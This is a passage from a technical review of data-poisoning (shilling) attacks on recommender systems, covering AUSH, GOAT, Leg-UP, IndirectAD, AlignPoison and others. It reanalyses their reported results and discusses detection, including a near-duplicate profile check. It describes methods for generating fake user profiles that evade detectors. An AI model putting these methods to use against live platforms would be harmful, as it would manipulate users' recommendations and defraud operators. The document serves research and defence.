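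Lin and colleagues also tried two plain GANs, the DCGAN that Christakopoulou and Banerjee had used and WGAN, a variant that trains more steadily. In most cases both did worse than simple hand-written attacks, and some of their shifts were negative. WGAN's main success was against the user autoencoder on the car products, where its hit ratio was 0.093 and AUSH's was 0.005. That result is doubtful because the published table gives WGAN identical numbers for random and for rarely rated targets, which looks like a copying error.

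The DCGAN's complete failure is surprising, because fifty new five-star ratings should raise a film's predictions somewhat, whatever else the accounts have rated. The random attack produced a shift of 1.63 against NMF. Lin and colleagues write that every attack gave the target the highest rating, but their 2022 follow-up describes the two GANs as learning their own rating for the target. If that was also true in 2020, many of the DCGAN's accounts may never have promoted the film. The description of the baseline also omits the editing stage that Christakopoulou and Banerjee relied on to make their attack work. The comparison shows that a GAN's raw output makes a poor attack, but it is not a fair test of their full method.

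Lin and colleagues conclude that AUSH did best in most categories. This is less true of the hit ratio among all users, the measure closest to an attacker's purpose. With random targets, AUSH came first in 4 of the 12 combinations of victim recommender and dataset. The segment attack also led in four, and the average and random attacks led in two each. With rarely rated targets, AUSH again came first in 4 of 12. Some gaps are tiny and the published tables give no error margins, so a few of these rankings could be due to chance.

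Three of AUSH's four wins with random targets came on MovieLens, and it won none on the Amazon car products. Each fake Amazon profile in this test had only six ratings, four of them copied from a real user. Four ratings show little about a person's taste, which may be why using a real user as a template helped less there.

Researchers still use AUSH for comparison. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026), AUSH put target items in the top 20 recommendations for 1.1% to 1.6% of users, depending on which of five victim models it attacked. These results can't be compared with those from 2020 because the victim models and list length differ.

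### What the network adds

Lin and colleagues tested AUSH with parts removed, against the item autoencoder on MovieLens. The results below average over random and rarely rated targets:

| Version | Prediction shift | HR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full AUSH | 1.50 | 0.168 |
| Without the discriminator | 1.50 | 0.185 |
| Reconstruction loss only | 1.44 | 0.144 |
| Adversarial loss only | 1.32 | 0.088 |
| Full AUSH, favouring highly rated films as fillers | 1.57 | 0.224 |
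| Average attack, for comparison | 1.24 | 0.107 |

AUSH was just as strong an attack without its discriminator, though removing it means AUSH is no longer a GAN. Trained with only the adversarial loss, it scored fewer hits than the average attack. The largest gain came from changing which 90 ratings it copied, a choice that doesn't involve a neural network.

Lin and colleagues did not compare AUSH with a simpler attack that adds three five-star ratings and the target rating to the 90 copied ratings. That test would show what the generator contributes beyond the template, because the shilling loss on its own is smallest when every selected film gets five stars, and those ratings can be assigned without a network. They did compare AUSH with the bandwagon and segment attacks, which give selected items the top rating but use invented filler ratings instead of copied ones.

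Copying also accounts for much of AUSH's resemblance to real users. Lin and colleagues generated 943 fake profiles, as many as MovieLens has real users, and measured the total variation distance between the two groups without halving it. AUSH scored 0.012 and the average attack 0.055, well below the DCGAN's 0.113 and the 0.126 for empty accounts. In each AUSH profile, 90 of the 94 ratings came from a real person. The templates also carry over some of the correlated tastes that this measure ignores.

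The discriminator might still help fake profiles escape detection, and Lin and colleagues credit the complete design with doing so. They ran an unsupervised detector, which needs no labelled examples of fraud, on fake profiles for ten target films. The detector did worst against full AUSH and the version trained on reconstruction alone. Results for the reconstruction version varied more from film to film, and in the worst case its profiles were easier to catch than full AUSH's. That version lacks both the shilling loss and the discriminator, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

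The 2022 follow-up has a cleaner test, on AUSH's successor, Leg-UP. Removing only the discriminator raised the share of fakes that a detector caught on MovieLens from 36% to 46%, and it strengthened the attack against all six victim models. On the car products, the share caught hardly changed, from 1.8% to 2.0%. The discriminator seems to make the fakes somewhat harder to detect but the attack somewhat weaker, and the amount depends on the data.

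The discriminator probably contributes only modestly to AUSH. The generator controls three ratings, so the discriminator's feedback can improve only those. According to its published formula, the discriminator is also a single layer that multiplies each rating by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability. It can learn that fake users rate a certain film too often, but it can't learn that a combination of ratings is odd, such as liking that film and disliking its sequel.

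Lin and colleagues called AUSH virtually undetectable but showed the result only as a chart. The follow-up gives figures. On MovieLens, the detector caught 18% of the fake users, and 15% of the accounts it flagged were fake, which works out to about 9 of the 50 fakes and about 51 real users. This makes it a poor filter, but it did three times better than picking accounts at random, since only 5% of all accounts were fake. It caught 32% of the fakes on FilmTrust and 7% on the car products.

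Later tests also suggest that most of AUSH's fake users evade the detector that Lin and colleagues used. *Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data* (2023) reports that the detector caught between 4% and 26% of them on three datasets.

### GOAT: copied items, generated ratings

In 2021 a second group published a different approach, GOAT, in *Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems?* GOAT copies the list of items a real user has rated and uses a GAN to generate all the ratings except the target item's.

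GOAT first builds a graph that links two items if at least one user has rated both. It then picks a real user at random as a template. The fake profile has as many ratings as the template's, up to a cap of 35 on the Chinese film site Douban and 18 on the product review site Ciao. GOAT draws items from the template's list, 30% as selected items and 70% as fillers, and skips items with very few ratings because they do little to make users similar. If the template has too few suitable items, GOAT takes others from the graph, preferring those linked to the ones already chosen. GOAT's profiles therefore vary in length, whereas every AUSH profile on MovieLens has exactly 94 ratings, a pattern that an operator could look for.

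The generator starts from one random number for each item on the list. One branch of the network turns these into provisional ratings, and another estimates how strongly each pair of items should influence each other. A graph convolution then replaces each provisional rating with a weighted sum over the related items. This smooths the ratings, so that a profile does not consist of ones and fives. GOAT's designers trained the generator with the loss

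$$L_G=-D(G(Z))+\psi\,\frac{1}{k}\left\|G(Z)-X\right\|^2$$

where $Z$ is the noise, $k$ the number of ratings and $\psi$ a weight, which they set to 10. The first part rewards output that the discriminator scores as real, and the second penalises distance from a reference list of ratings $X$.

In GOAT, the "real" rating given to the discriminator for each item is the item's average over all users, not the template user's own rating. The generator's noise input also does not identify the items being rated. GOAT's designers acknowledge that a generated rating does not correspond to a specific item, and that the model learns rating patterns for a whole set of items. On Douban it learned one pattern in which all ratings lie between 3 and 4, and another in which selected items get somewhat higher ratings than fillers. A GOAT profile therefore keeps a real user's choice of films but not that user's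 ratings, while AUSH keeps both.

GOAT's target items had average ratings below 2, and none appeared in any user's top ten before the attack. The fake users gave them four stars, since five might look suspicious. The table shows the share of Douban users who had the target film in their top ten when the number of fake accounts promoting it was 5% of the number of real accounts, or about 142.

| Attack | BPR | APR | NeuMF | NGCF |
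|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT | 63.6% | 88.7% | 11.2% | 3.1% |
| AUSH | 17.6% | 19.6% | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Influence-function attack | 39.5% | 1.5% | 6.6% | 2.7% |
| Christakopoulou and Banerjee's attack | 2.8% | 10.5% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Average attack | 1.2% | 0.2% | 4.1% | 0.1% |

BPR is matrix factorisation trained to rank items a user chose above items the user didn't. APR adds small disturbances during BPR's training to make it more robust. NeuMF combines factorisation with a neural network, and NGCF passes information along the graph of users and items. The influence-function attack optimises fake ratings using the real users who most affect the target's recommendations. In this comparison, Christakopoulou and Banerjee's attack included its editing stage and had a visible effect, though much smaller than GOAT's.

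APR was the most vulnerable of the four, even though it was trained to be robust. GOAT's designers suggest that this training helps the model fit the fake users' data too.

The large lead depends on promoting a single film. With ten targets on Douban, GOAT reached 7.7% on BPR against 7.5% for the influence-function attack, and 2.8% on APR against 2.7% for AUSH. On Ciao, GOAT lost some comparisons. With a single target and 5% fake accounts, it reached 3.5% on BPR, while AUSH reached 4.9% and a mixture of hand-written attacks reached 6.9%. With ten targets, it reached 5.0% on NeuMF, while the random attack reached 8.3%.

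Adding more fake users did not always help the attack. On Ciao, GOAT's hit ratio for a single target on BPR fell from 2.1% to 1.6% when the fake accounts rose from 2% to 3% of the number of real ones. GOAT's designers attribute such losses to the filler and selected items used as camouflage, because a fake profile promotes these too, and they compete with the target for the same ten places in a user's recommendations. They think AUSH is prone to this because it copies real users' ratings of popular items unchanged.

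Because of the same camouflage, an operator who watches only overall accuracy would probably miss the attack. The recommenders' accuracy for real users stayed about the same under attack and occasionally improved, perhaps because the copied choices served as extra training data.

GOAT's designers also tested the attacks against three detectors, one unsupervised, one partly supervised and one fully supervised. AUSH and GOAT were the hardest attacks to detect, but both became easier to catch as the number of fake accounts grew, which matters for the claim that one attack can be both hidden and effective. At 1% fake accounts, the partly supervised detector failed on Douban against every attack, including the hand-written ones. But GOAT's single-film attack also had almost no effect on Douban at that size, reaching no users on three of the recommenders and 0.04% of users on NGCF. The strong results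 in the table come from an attack five times larger.

Like the AUSH experiments, the GOAT experiments don't show how much the GAN itself contributes. They compare GOAT only with average attacks that use randomly chosen items, so its advantage could come from the copied lists of items, the generated ratings or both. A natural test would be to give the same copied lists plain average ratings, perhaps with a little noise.

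### Looking for the original

Copying a real user's ratings leaves evidence that inventing a profile from noise does not, because the original is in the operator's database. A fake MovieLens user might share 90 ratings with a real one, including the number of stars. Two unrelated users with 94 and 106 ratings would share about six films if they chose at random from the 1,682 available. Popular films raise that number, but unrelated users also give the same film different ratings, so 90 identical ratings would be very hard to explain as chance.

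This suggests checking for near-duplicates by finding, for each account, the other account that contains the largest share of its ratings. With 50 fake users added, MovieLens 100K has fewer than half a million pairs of accounts, which a computer can easily compare. A large shop would need a faster way to find candidate matches.

Cosine similarity, a common way to compare two profiles, falls when one profile is much longer than the other. If the template user had rated 94 films, the similarity to the copy would be about 0.96. With 300 films, it would drop to about 0.54, assuming ratings of equal size, even though all 90 of the copy's fillers would still match. An operator should therefore measure what share of the shorter profile appears in the longer one.

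The check would also flag the template users, who are innocent. The dates of the ratings should usually distinguish the original from the copy, because the copy has to come later. The 50 suspects would also all have given the same film five stars.

This weakness comes from the template method itself, however convincing the generator's three ratings are. It doesn't show up in the film-by-film distances because a generator can score well on them by copying from its training examples, and AUSH copies most of every MovieLens profile by design. An attacker could defeat the check by mixing several people's histories, but the profiles would then lose some of the consistent taste that made a template worth copying.

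GOAT would be harder to find this way because its ratings do not match the template user's. The lists of rated items would still match, especially when the template user had rated fewer items than the cap and GOAT copied nearly all of them. A check for GOAT would have to ignore the ratings and compare the lists, giving less weight to widely rated items.

The closest published test is in *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). Its detector first compares every pair of users and flags those who are too similar, along with users who have an unusual share of unpopular items. A small language model then checks the titles and descriptions of the items in each flagged history to judge whether a real person could have produced it. GOAT was not among the attacks used to train the model, but on MovieLens 1M the detector caught all of GOAT's fake users and wrongly flagged only 0.07% of real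 ones, about four people. On Amazon clothing data it caught 96.7% of the fake users and wrongly flagged 0.51% of real ones.

Those are strong results against a template attack, but they don't show how well a near-duplicate check would work. Li and colleagues do not report which part of the system caught the GOAT profiles, and they did not test AUSH. Their filter also compares users after compressing each history into a few main directions of taste, so two fans of the same genre can look alike even if neither history was copied from the other.

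An attacker can also take the templates from another recommender system. *Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles* (2020) describes an attack that promotes an item by copying up to a fixed number of users from one system to another. A search of the target site's accounts will not find the original histories, since they belong to a different company. Even if the two companies compared their records, a match would prove little, because an honest customer who uses both sites may have much the same history on each.

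## Attacking a recommender the attacker cannot inspect

AUSH and GOAT make plausible profiles without checking whether they will change any recommendations. An attacker could instead choose the fake ratings for their effect, using a surrogate model to predict what the victim model will recommend after training on them.

### A problem inside a problem

Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, write this as an optimisation problem with two levels, like the definition of poisoning in Wang and colleagues' survey:

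$$\min_{\hat X}\; L_{\text{adv}}(R_{\theta^*})\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\Big[L_{\text{train}}(X,R_\theta)+L_{\text{train}}(\hat X,\hat R_\theta)\Big]$$

Here $X$ is the real data, $\hat X$ the fake data and $\theta$ the surrogate's parameters, while $R_\theta$ and $\hat R_\theta$ are its predictions for real and fake users. The inner problem is the ordinary training of a recommender that can't tell the two kinds of data apart. The outer problem is the attacker's, and for promoting an item *k* its loss is

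$$L_{\text{adv}}=-\sum_{u}\log\frac{e^{r_{uk}}}{\sum_i e^{r_{ui}}}$$

where $r_{ui}$ is real user *u*'s predicted score for item *i*. The fraction grows only if the target's score rises relative to the other items' scores. The loss is therefore closer to the hit ratio than to the prediction shift.

The data in this study are clicks instead of star ratings, so each entry is 0 or 1. Even a small problem with 100 fake users and 300 items has 30,000 entries and $2^{30000}$ possible sets of fake data, far too many to try. The attacker therefore uses gradient descent. They train the surrogate on the current fake data, calculate how a small change in each entry would alter the loss, move the entries in the direction that lowers it, convert them back to 0s and 1s, and repeat.

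The difficult step is the gradient, because fake data can affect the loss in two ways:

$$\nabla_{\hat X}L_{\text{adv}}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \hat X}}_{\text{directly}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta^*}\cdot\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial \hat X}}_{\text{through training}}$$

In ordinary matrix factorisation the direct part is zero, because a real user's predicted score is the product of a user vector and an item vector, and the fake data do not appear in that product. They affect the score only by changing those vectors during training.

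Training is a series of many small updates, each starting from the result of the previous one. To find the effect of a single fake click, the attacker has to trace it through every update, which means storing the whole model after each one. Memory and time grow with the number of updates multiplied by the size of the model. A factorisation model with 128 numbers for each of 27,000 users and items has about 3.5 million parameters, so 100 updates would require storing about 350 million numbers. The attacker also has to repeat the calculation each time the fake data change.

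### What earlier attacks left out

Earlier attacks avoided this computation by using only the direct part of the gradient, which requires a surrogate whose predictions depend explicitly on the data. The 2016 attack by Li and colleagues used matrix factorisation trained by alternating least squares, a method that solves for the item vectors with the user vectors held fixed, then does the reverse. The resulting formula for the predictions contains the fake data, so it has a direct derivative with respect to them. But this derivative treats the user vectors as constants, even though the fake data change them too.

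Tang and colleagues write that all four earlier studies they examined ignored the part of the gradient that runs through training. This doesn't seem true of one of the four, by Christakopoulou and Banerjee, who retrained the victim model after every trial change, so their measurements included the effect of training.

Tracing the effect back through the model's updates is called unrolling, and a compromise is to unroll only the last few. On artificial data with 900 real and 100 fake users, Tang and colleagues trained a factorisation model for 100 updates. Unrolling all of them put the target in the top ten for 57% of real users, and unrolling only the last five put it there for 37%. The attack hardly changed the model's accuracy on other items.

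With an item autoencoder as the surrogate, unrolling the training updates worked much better than using only the direct part of the gradient. Unrolling all 100 updates gives the most exact gradient, but it did not produce the best attack. Tang and colleagues suggest that a little error in the gradient helps the search escape poor solutions.

They also criticized the earlier studies for using the same model as surrogate and victim. Those results show what an attacker with perfect knowledge of the victim could do, but not whether the attack would work on a different model.

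### Transfer to other recommenders

To test transfer, Tang and colleagues used data from Gowalla, a service on which people checked in at places they visited. They kept 13,100 users and 14,000 venues, and added 131 fake users, equal to 1% of the real users. The surrogate was WRMF, a form of matrix factorisation for clicks and visits, and they unrolled 10% of its training. Each attack promoted five venues together, and a hit meant that at least one of them appeared in a user's top 50 recommendations.

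| Victim model | Popular venues, before | After | Unpopular venues, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 10.14% | 14.05% | 0.05% | 1.83% |
| Item autoencoder | 10.43% | 12.68% | 0.05% | 1.39% |
| NeuMF | 11.77% | 12.54% | 0.18% | 1.75% |
| Mult-VAE | 9.57% | 16.82% | 0.25% | 1.14% |
| CML | 11.59% | 15.95% | 0.19% | 1.74% |
| Item comparison | 14.98% | 25.54% | 0.69% | 1.94% |

Mult-VAE is an autoencoder that represents each user's taste as a probability distribution. CML places users and items in a shared space and recommends the items nearest each user. The last row shows the classic neighbourhood method, which compares items.

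The attack raised the hit ratio in every case, so fake users shaped on one model can work on others. The size of the increase depended little on how closely the victim resembled the surrogate. For popular venues, the hit ratio rose by 3.9 percentage points on WRMF, the surrogate itself, and by 10.6 on item comparison, the least similar model in the table. Lam and Riedl had recommended item comparison to operators in 2004 as the harder method to attack.

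Transfer was less reliable with other surrogates. Fake users shaped with the older direct gradient did worse in most cases, and item comparison weakened every attack except the one in the table. For the item autoencoder, unrolling was no better than the direct gradient in most cases, unlike on the artificial data. Evidently, solving the surrogate's problem better does not always produce a better attack on a different model.

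Most of the absolute gains support Tang and colleagues' conclusion that unpopular items are harder to promote, although with NeuMF, unpopular venues gained twice as much as popular ones. In relative terms, unpopular venues gained far more because they started from almost zero. But fewer than 2% of users would have seen any of the five unpopular venues.

The fake users in the experiment visited popular and unpopular venues in much the same proportions as real people and did not form a cluster among WRMF's user vectors, but they did form one among Mult-VAE's. This is a weakness in the attack, because an operator might find fake users by looking at how a different type of model represents them, and the attacker can't know which model to fool.

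### Leg-UP puts the attack into the GAN

Nothing in Tang and colleagues' loss rewards realistic profiles. AUSH had the opposite gap, and its successor, Leg-UP, tries to close both. As *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* describes, it adds the attacker's loss on a surrogate to the standard GAN formula:

$$\min_G\max_D\;\;\mathbb{E}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}[\log(1-D(G(x')))]-\sum_u\log\frac{e^{\tilde r_{u,t}}}{\sum_j e^{\tilde r_{u,j}}}$$

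Here $x$ is a real profile, $x'$ is part of a real user's profile, used as a template, and $\tilde r_{u,t}$ is the score the surrogate predicts for the target after training on both real and fake profiles. The generator now has two objectives that can conflict.

Leg-UP starts like AUSH by taking ratings from random real users. Where AUSH copied them unchanged, Leg-UP passes them through an autoencoder, which gives each item a preference score between 0 and 1. It then converts the scores to stars using thresholds that it learns separately for each fake user:

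$$\text{stars}_{v,i}=1+\sum_{k=1}^{4}\mathbf{1}\left[s_{v,i}>t_{v,k}\right]$$

where $s_{v,i}$ is fake user *v*'s score for item *i*, and the sum counts how many of that user's four thresholds $t_{v,1},\dots,t_{v,4}$ it exceeds. Fixed rounding turns a score of 0.85 into five stars for everyone. With learned thresholds, a harsh fake user whose highest threshold is 0.9 would give four.

As is usual with discrete ratings, the thresholds give no useful gradient, so during training Leg-UP replaces the sudden jump at each one with three connected line segments that always slope upwards a little. Leg-UP uses WRMF as the surrogate and unrolls only the last step of WRMF's training.

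Leg-UP's designers tested it on seven datasets and six victim models, mostly with 50 fake users. It achieved the highest hit ratio in 30 of the 42 combinations, followed by the 2005 segment attack with eight and Tang and colleagues' attack with two. The comparison with Tang and colleagues' attack is a little unfair because the tested version unrolled only one step, whereas the original unrolled a tenth of the training.

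The table gives HR@10 for Leg-UP and AUSH on three of the datasets. SVD is a standard factorisation model, and Slope One predicts ratings from the average difference in ratings between pairs of items.

| Victim model | MovieLens, Leg-UP | AUSH | FilmTrust, Leg-UP | AUSH | Car products, Leg-UP | AUSH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item autoencoder | 1.5% | 9.9% | 71.8% | 83.3% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
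| User autoencoder | 64.5% | 20.1% | 99.97% | 35.5% | 63.7% | 80.0% |
| SVD | 85.8% | 55.2% | 95.9% | 92.5% | 87.8% | 86.5% |
| NMF | 24.6% | 18.5% | 34.4% | 28.2% | 16.4% | 14.7% |
| NeuMF | 18.3% | 31.3% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.3% | 37.1% |
| Slope One | 58.4% | 2.6% | 40.6% | 6.8% | 11.3% | 8.7% |

Leg-UP beat AUSH against SVD, NMF and Slope One on all three datasets, often by a wide margin. It did worse than AUSH against NeuMF, a neural network, on every dataset, even though AUSH was trained without a recommender to attack. Training fake users against a factorisation model seems to help most when attacking other simple models, and much less reliably when attacking neural networks.

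The very high figures should be read with caution, because the published tables omit the hit ratios before the attack. It is also surprising that 50 accounts among about 2,900 could get a product recommended to nearly every customer. In the same group's earlier paper, AUSH had a hit ratio of 0.5% against the user autoencoder on the car products, compared with 80% here. Details such as the choice of target products may differ, but a change that large suggests that these results depend heavily on the set-up.

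### How much depends on the surrogate

An attacker who can't see the victim model has to guess which surrogate model to use in its place. The Leg-UP paper also tested an item autoencoder and SVD++, an extended factorisation model, as surrogates. It reports that the choice mostly made little difference, but its results include some very large exceptions. On Amazon's tools and home improvement data, with a user autoencoder as the victim, Leg-UP put the target item in the top ten for 0.4% of users when the surrogate was an item autoencoder and for all users when it was SVD++.

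Against NeuMF, both of these surrogates gave hit ratios below 2% on the tools data and below 1% on the grocery data, while WRMF appears to have given 55% and 86% respectively. The two WRMF figures come from a test of attack sizes with an unnamed victim model, but the test's results match those for NeuMF exactly on all three datasets in the table above.

Matching the surrogate to the victim's type did not guarantee success either. Against the item autoencoder on the tools data, an item-autoencoder surrogate achieved a hit ratio of 71%, while SVD++ achieved 93%. Attacks can therefore transfer from surrogate to victim, but an attacker has no evident way to tell in advance whether a given surrogate will lead to a hit ratio of 1% or 80%.

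### What each part of Leg-UP contributes

Replacing the learned thresholds with fixed rounding reduced the hit ratio on MovieLens from 24.6% to 0.8% against NMF, and from 18.3% to 1.6% against NeuMF. On FilmTrust, however, fixed rounding was very slightly better against three of the six models.

Learned thresholds made the attack stronger but easier to detect. The detector caught 36% of the fake users on both MovieLens and FilmTrust when the attack used learned thresholds, but 16% and 21% when it used rounding instead. On MovieLens, a third of the accounts that the detector flagged were fake, compared with 5% of all accounts, although the designers of Leg-UP call the attack virtually undetectable.

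Whether the discriminator helped the attack depended on the dataset. On MovieLens, removing it strengthened the attack, and the hit ratio against NeuMF tripled to 56%. On the car products, removing it weakened the attack against all six victim models, and the hit ratio against the user autoencoder dropped from 64% to 0.03%. Because the results vary this much and have no error margins, the discriminator's effect on a new dataset is hard to predict.

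### Attackers who see only part of the data

Tang and colleagues, like Leg-UP's designers, gave the attacker every user's history. Aiolli, Conti and colleagues, in *On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems*, consider that unrealistic, because an outsider has to collect public ratings page by page while the site tries to block automated visits. They simulated this collection on seven datasets, treating each user and each item as a linked page. A film's page lists the users who rated it, and a user's page lists the films that person rated.

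The order of the visits greatly affected how much of the rating network they revealed. Choosing pages at random revealed little. Visiting pages with many links first usually revealed more than 60% of the network in the smaller datasets after a small share of the pages, because a popular film's page links to hundreds of users.

Aiolli and colleagues then built fake profiles from what the crawler had found after visiting 0.5% of the pages. They used the random, average and bandwagon attacks, and one that copies real profiles and raises the target's rating. They attacked a neighbourhood recommender that used the 40 nearest neighbours, and the number of fake users was 5% of the number of real ones.

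Every attack based on crawled data failed on the larger datasets and on BookCrossing, a book site with 1,891 users and 17,631 books. Aiolli and colleagues consider BookCrossing the most realistic of the smaller datasets because it has many more items than users and very few ratings per item. The attacks succeeded on FilmTrust with every crawling method except random visits. This version of FilmTrust had only about 3,600 pages, so 0.5% of them is about 18 pages.

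The attacks generally raised the target's predicted rating by about one star, but that was usually not enough to put it in any user's top ten. Attacks of this size would also be expensive on a large site, since equaling 5% of the users in the Netflix dataset would take 24,000 fake accounts.

These failures are only weak evidence that a site is safe when an attacker has partial data. On the Netflix data, 0.5% of the pages is about 2,500, and a patient attacker might well collect more, although Aiolli and colleagues argue that a real attacker would see an even smaller share of a large site. They also tested only simple attacks on one type of recommender. An attack that uses a surrogate might make better use of the same data, or it might fail because there was too little data to train the surrogate.

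### Promoting one item through another

In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) present an attack that needs only part of the data and does not use a GAN. They argue that poisoning has seemed impractical because most attacks need fake users equal to at least 1% of the real ones, or 10,000 accounts on a site with a million users. Their attack needs 0.05%, or 500 accounts.

The idea is to promote a second item, the trigger, that the intended audience is more likely to accept. The fake users click on both items, so the recommender learns to associate them. For example, someone selling an obscure science fiction novel might choose a more appealing one as the trigger. The obscure novel would then benefit if the recommender suggested the trigger more often.

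To choose the trigger, IndirectAD tries promoting each candidate for one round on a surrogate and picks the item for which the attacker's loss falls most. It then shapes the fake users with the two-level method, using a loss that combines both items:

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{target}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{trigger}}$$

with $\alpha$ normally set to 0.5. The surrogate was WRMF trained on half of the users, while the victim models trained on all of them. Half is a far more generous share than an outsider's crawl is likely to produce, but the test at least drops the assumption of complete knowledge.

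This table shows HR@20 before and after an attack with 0.05% fake users:

| Dataset | Fake users | WRMF | Item autoencoder | Mult-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 5 | 0 → 0.38% | 0 → 0.10% | 0 → 0.48% |
| Amazon arts and crafts | 4 | 0.01% → 0.03% | 0.02% → 0.02% | 0.08% → 0.17% |
| Steam games | 7 | 0 → 0.83% | 0 → 0.24% | 0 → 0.12% |
| MovieLens 1M | 1 | 5.82% → 6.20% | 5.57% → 5.99% | 7.04% → 7.25% |

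For the books, the attack targeted a group of users with similar tastes. All the percentages in that row are multiples of 0.0952%, or one person in 1,050. If the group had 1,050 people, five fake users got the book recommended to between one and five of them, and the attack on WRMF with ten fake users reached 12 (1.14%). That is about one person per fake account, which is efficient for a book that nobody would otherwise have seen, but the audience is still very small.

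The attack had little effect beyond those few readers. In further tests with 0.1% fake users, the target book's average rank after the attack was still between about 19,600 and 20,400 out of 20,679.

On MovieLens, adding a single fake user changes the results by no more than the normal variation between training runs. Mao and colleagues report two sets of results without any attack, and for Mult-VAE these differ by 0.63 percentage points. The largest gain from a single fake user on MovieLens is 0.42 percentage points.

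IndirectAD's advantage over Tang and colleagues' attack also varies between experiments. In the main results, Tang and colleagues' attack achieved nothing in most cases. In a later test on the books with a randomly chosen audience, it reached 0.15% of users with 0.05% fake accounts, while IndirectAD reached 0.19%, a difference within the error margins. With 0.1% fake accounts, IndirectAD clearly led, by 0.74% to 0.31%. The evidence that a trigger helps is therefore good with 0.1% fake accounts but uncertain with 0.05%.

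Fake users who all click on the same unusual pair of items leave a pattern. Mao and colleagues built a simple detector that scores each account by how often other people choose the same pairs. They measured its AUC, the probability that it rates a random fake account as more suspicious than a random real one, where 0.5 is chance. Against the original attack with 0.1% fake accounts, the AUC was 0.72. When only 30% of the fake users clicked on both items, the AUC fell to 0.61, but the attack also reached fewer real users, 0.40% instead of 0.74%.

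They also ran an established detector from 2015, which the Leg-UP paper had used, and describe its highest AUC of 0.22 as extremely low. A score so far below 0.5 means that the detector usually rated the fake accounts as less suspicious than the real ones. Reversing its ranking would have given an AUC of 0.78, better than the detector that Mao and colleagues built for the purpose. An operator would have to know to reverse the ranking, but the result shows that the fake accounts could be told apart from real ones to some extent.

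### Recommenders that generate item codes

A newer type of recommender works like a language model. It gives each item a short code made of several tokens, reads the codes of the items a person has recently chosen, and generates the code of the next item one token at a time. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested how easily false user histories can steer such systems in *AlignPoison*.

The attacker sees no real users' histories and knows nothing about the model's parameters, but can see the catalogue, request recommendations for made-up histories and add false histories to the training data. The aim is narrower than in the other attacks, because the target should be recommended only to people who have just chosen a particular popular item, again called the trigger.

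In a simple version of the attack, Zhang and colleagues made 1% of the training histories for Amazon's industrial and scientific products false. False histories made of random items followed by the target raised the target's hit ratio in the top ten by 0.1 percentage points, while inserting the trigger just before the target raised it by 43.3 points. The model predicts the next item from a sequence, so repeating this pair at the end of the false histories teaches it to predict the target after the trigger.

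AlignPoison selects the items that come before the trigger instead of using random ones. It favours items that the recommender often suggests and that already lead it to recommend the trigger, so the false histories resemble those in which the trigger would naturally occur. On Amazon's office products, with 0.5% false histories, the hit ratio in the top three rose by 16.6 points when AlignPoison used both criteria, 11.2 when it used only the link to the trigger and 4.8 when it used only how often the recommender suggests an item, compared with 10.0 for random items.

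The table shows the rise in HR@10, in percentage points:

| Dataset | False histories | AlignPoison | Random items | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial products | 0.5% | 36.7 | 19.9 | 22.7 |
| Industrial products | 1% | 52.4 | 43.3 | 43.9 |
| Office products | 0.5% | 21.5 | 15.0 | 11.5 |
| Office products | 1% | 33.9 | 33.5 | 11.9 |
| Short videos | 0.5% | 23.2 | 11.3 | 9.3 |
| Short videos | 1% | 23.0 | 9.8 | 6.9 |

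Simply placing the trigger before the target accounts for a large part of the effect in every row, and for nearly all of it on office products with 1% false histories. In one example, the trigger was a digital caliper and the target was a metal hose clamp. For a person who had just chosen the caliper, the clamp was not in the clean model's top 50, but the poisoned model ranked it first.

These figures cannot be compared with the hit ratios for the other attacks because they cover only histories that end with the trigger. If one shopper in a hundred had most recently chosen the caliper, a rise of 36.7 points among them would amount to 0.37% of all shoppers. The attack may still be useful to a seller, since those shoppers are the likely buyers. Operators have reason to check the recommendations that follow particular popular items, because the accuracy of other recommendations stayed almost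 the same on the two sets of Amazon products and fell only slightly for the videos.

Zhang and colleagues used the same 2015 detector as Mao and colleagues. With the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of real users, it caught between 0% and 1.2% of the fake ones, about what random flagging would catch. That detector looks for suspicious links between users and items, but AlignPoison relies on the order of two items at the end of a history. A detector that counts sudden increases in such pairs would be a more demanding test.

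## Fake users from diffusion models and language models

GANs are known to be unstable to train, and they can produce fake users that are near-copies of a single profile. Newer attacks use other generative models to avoid these problems or to produce more than ratings. Some use diffusion models, which are best known for generating images. Others use language models to write product reviews or to simulate whole customers.

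### Generating users by removing noise

A diffusion model learns to clean up data that a program has deliberately spoiled. Training starts with a real example $z_0$, in this case a list of numbers describing one user, and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

As the step number *t* rises, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Suppose one of the user's numbers is 2. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.81, it becomes 1.8 plus 0.44 times a random draw. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.01, it becomes 0.2 plus 0.995 times a random draw, and almost nothing of the user is left. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy numbers and the step number and estimates the noise. Training minimises the squared error of that estimate:

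$$L_{\text{diff}}=\mathbb{E}\left\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)-\epsilon\right\|^2$$

To generate a new user, the program starts from pure noise and works backwards. At each step, it subtracts part of the estimated noise and adds a little fresh noise. The final numbers describe a user who resembles the real ones but need not match any of them.

Training a diffusion model should be steadier than training a GAN because the network predicts noise that the program added, so the correct answer is known and fixed, whereas a GAN's generator is trained against a discriminator that keeps changing. Diffusion should also preserve more variety. Every real user in the training data contributes to the loss, so large errors on unusual users raise it, whereas a GAN's generator can pass the discriminator with one convincing kind of profile. However, an attacker may lose some of that variety by steering every fake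 user towards the same item.

### DLDA: steering the generator and spreading its output

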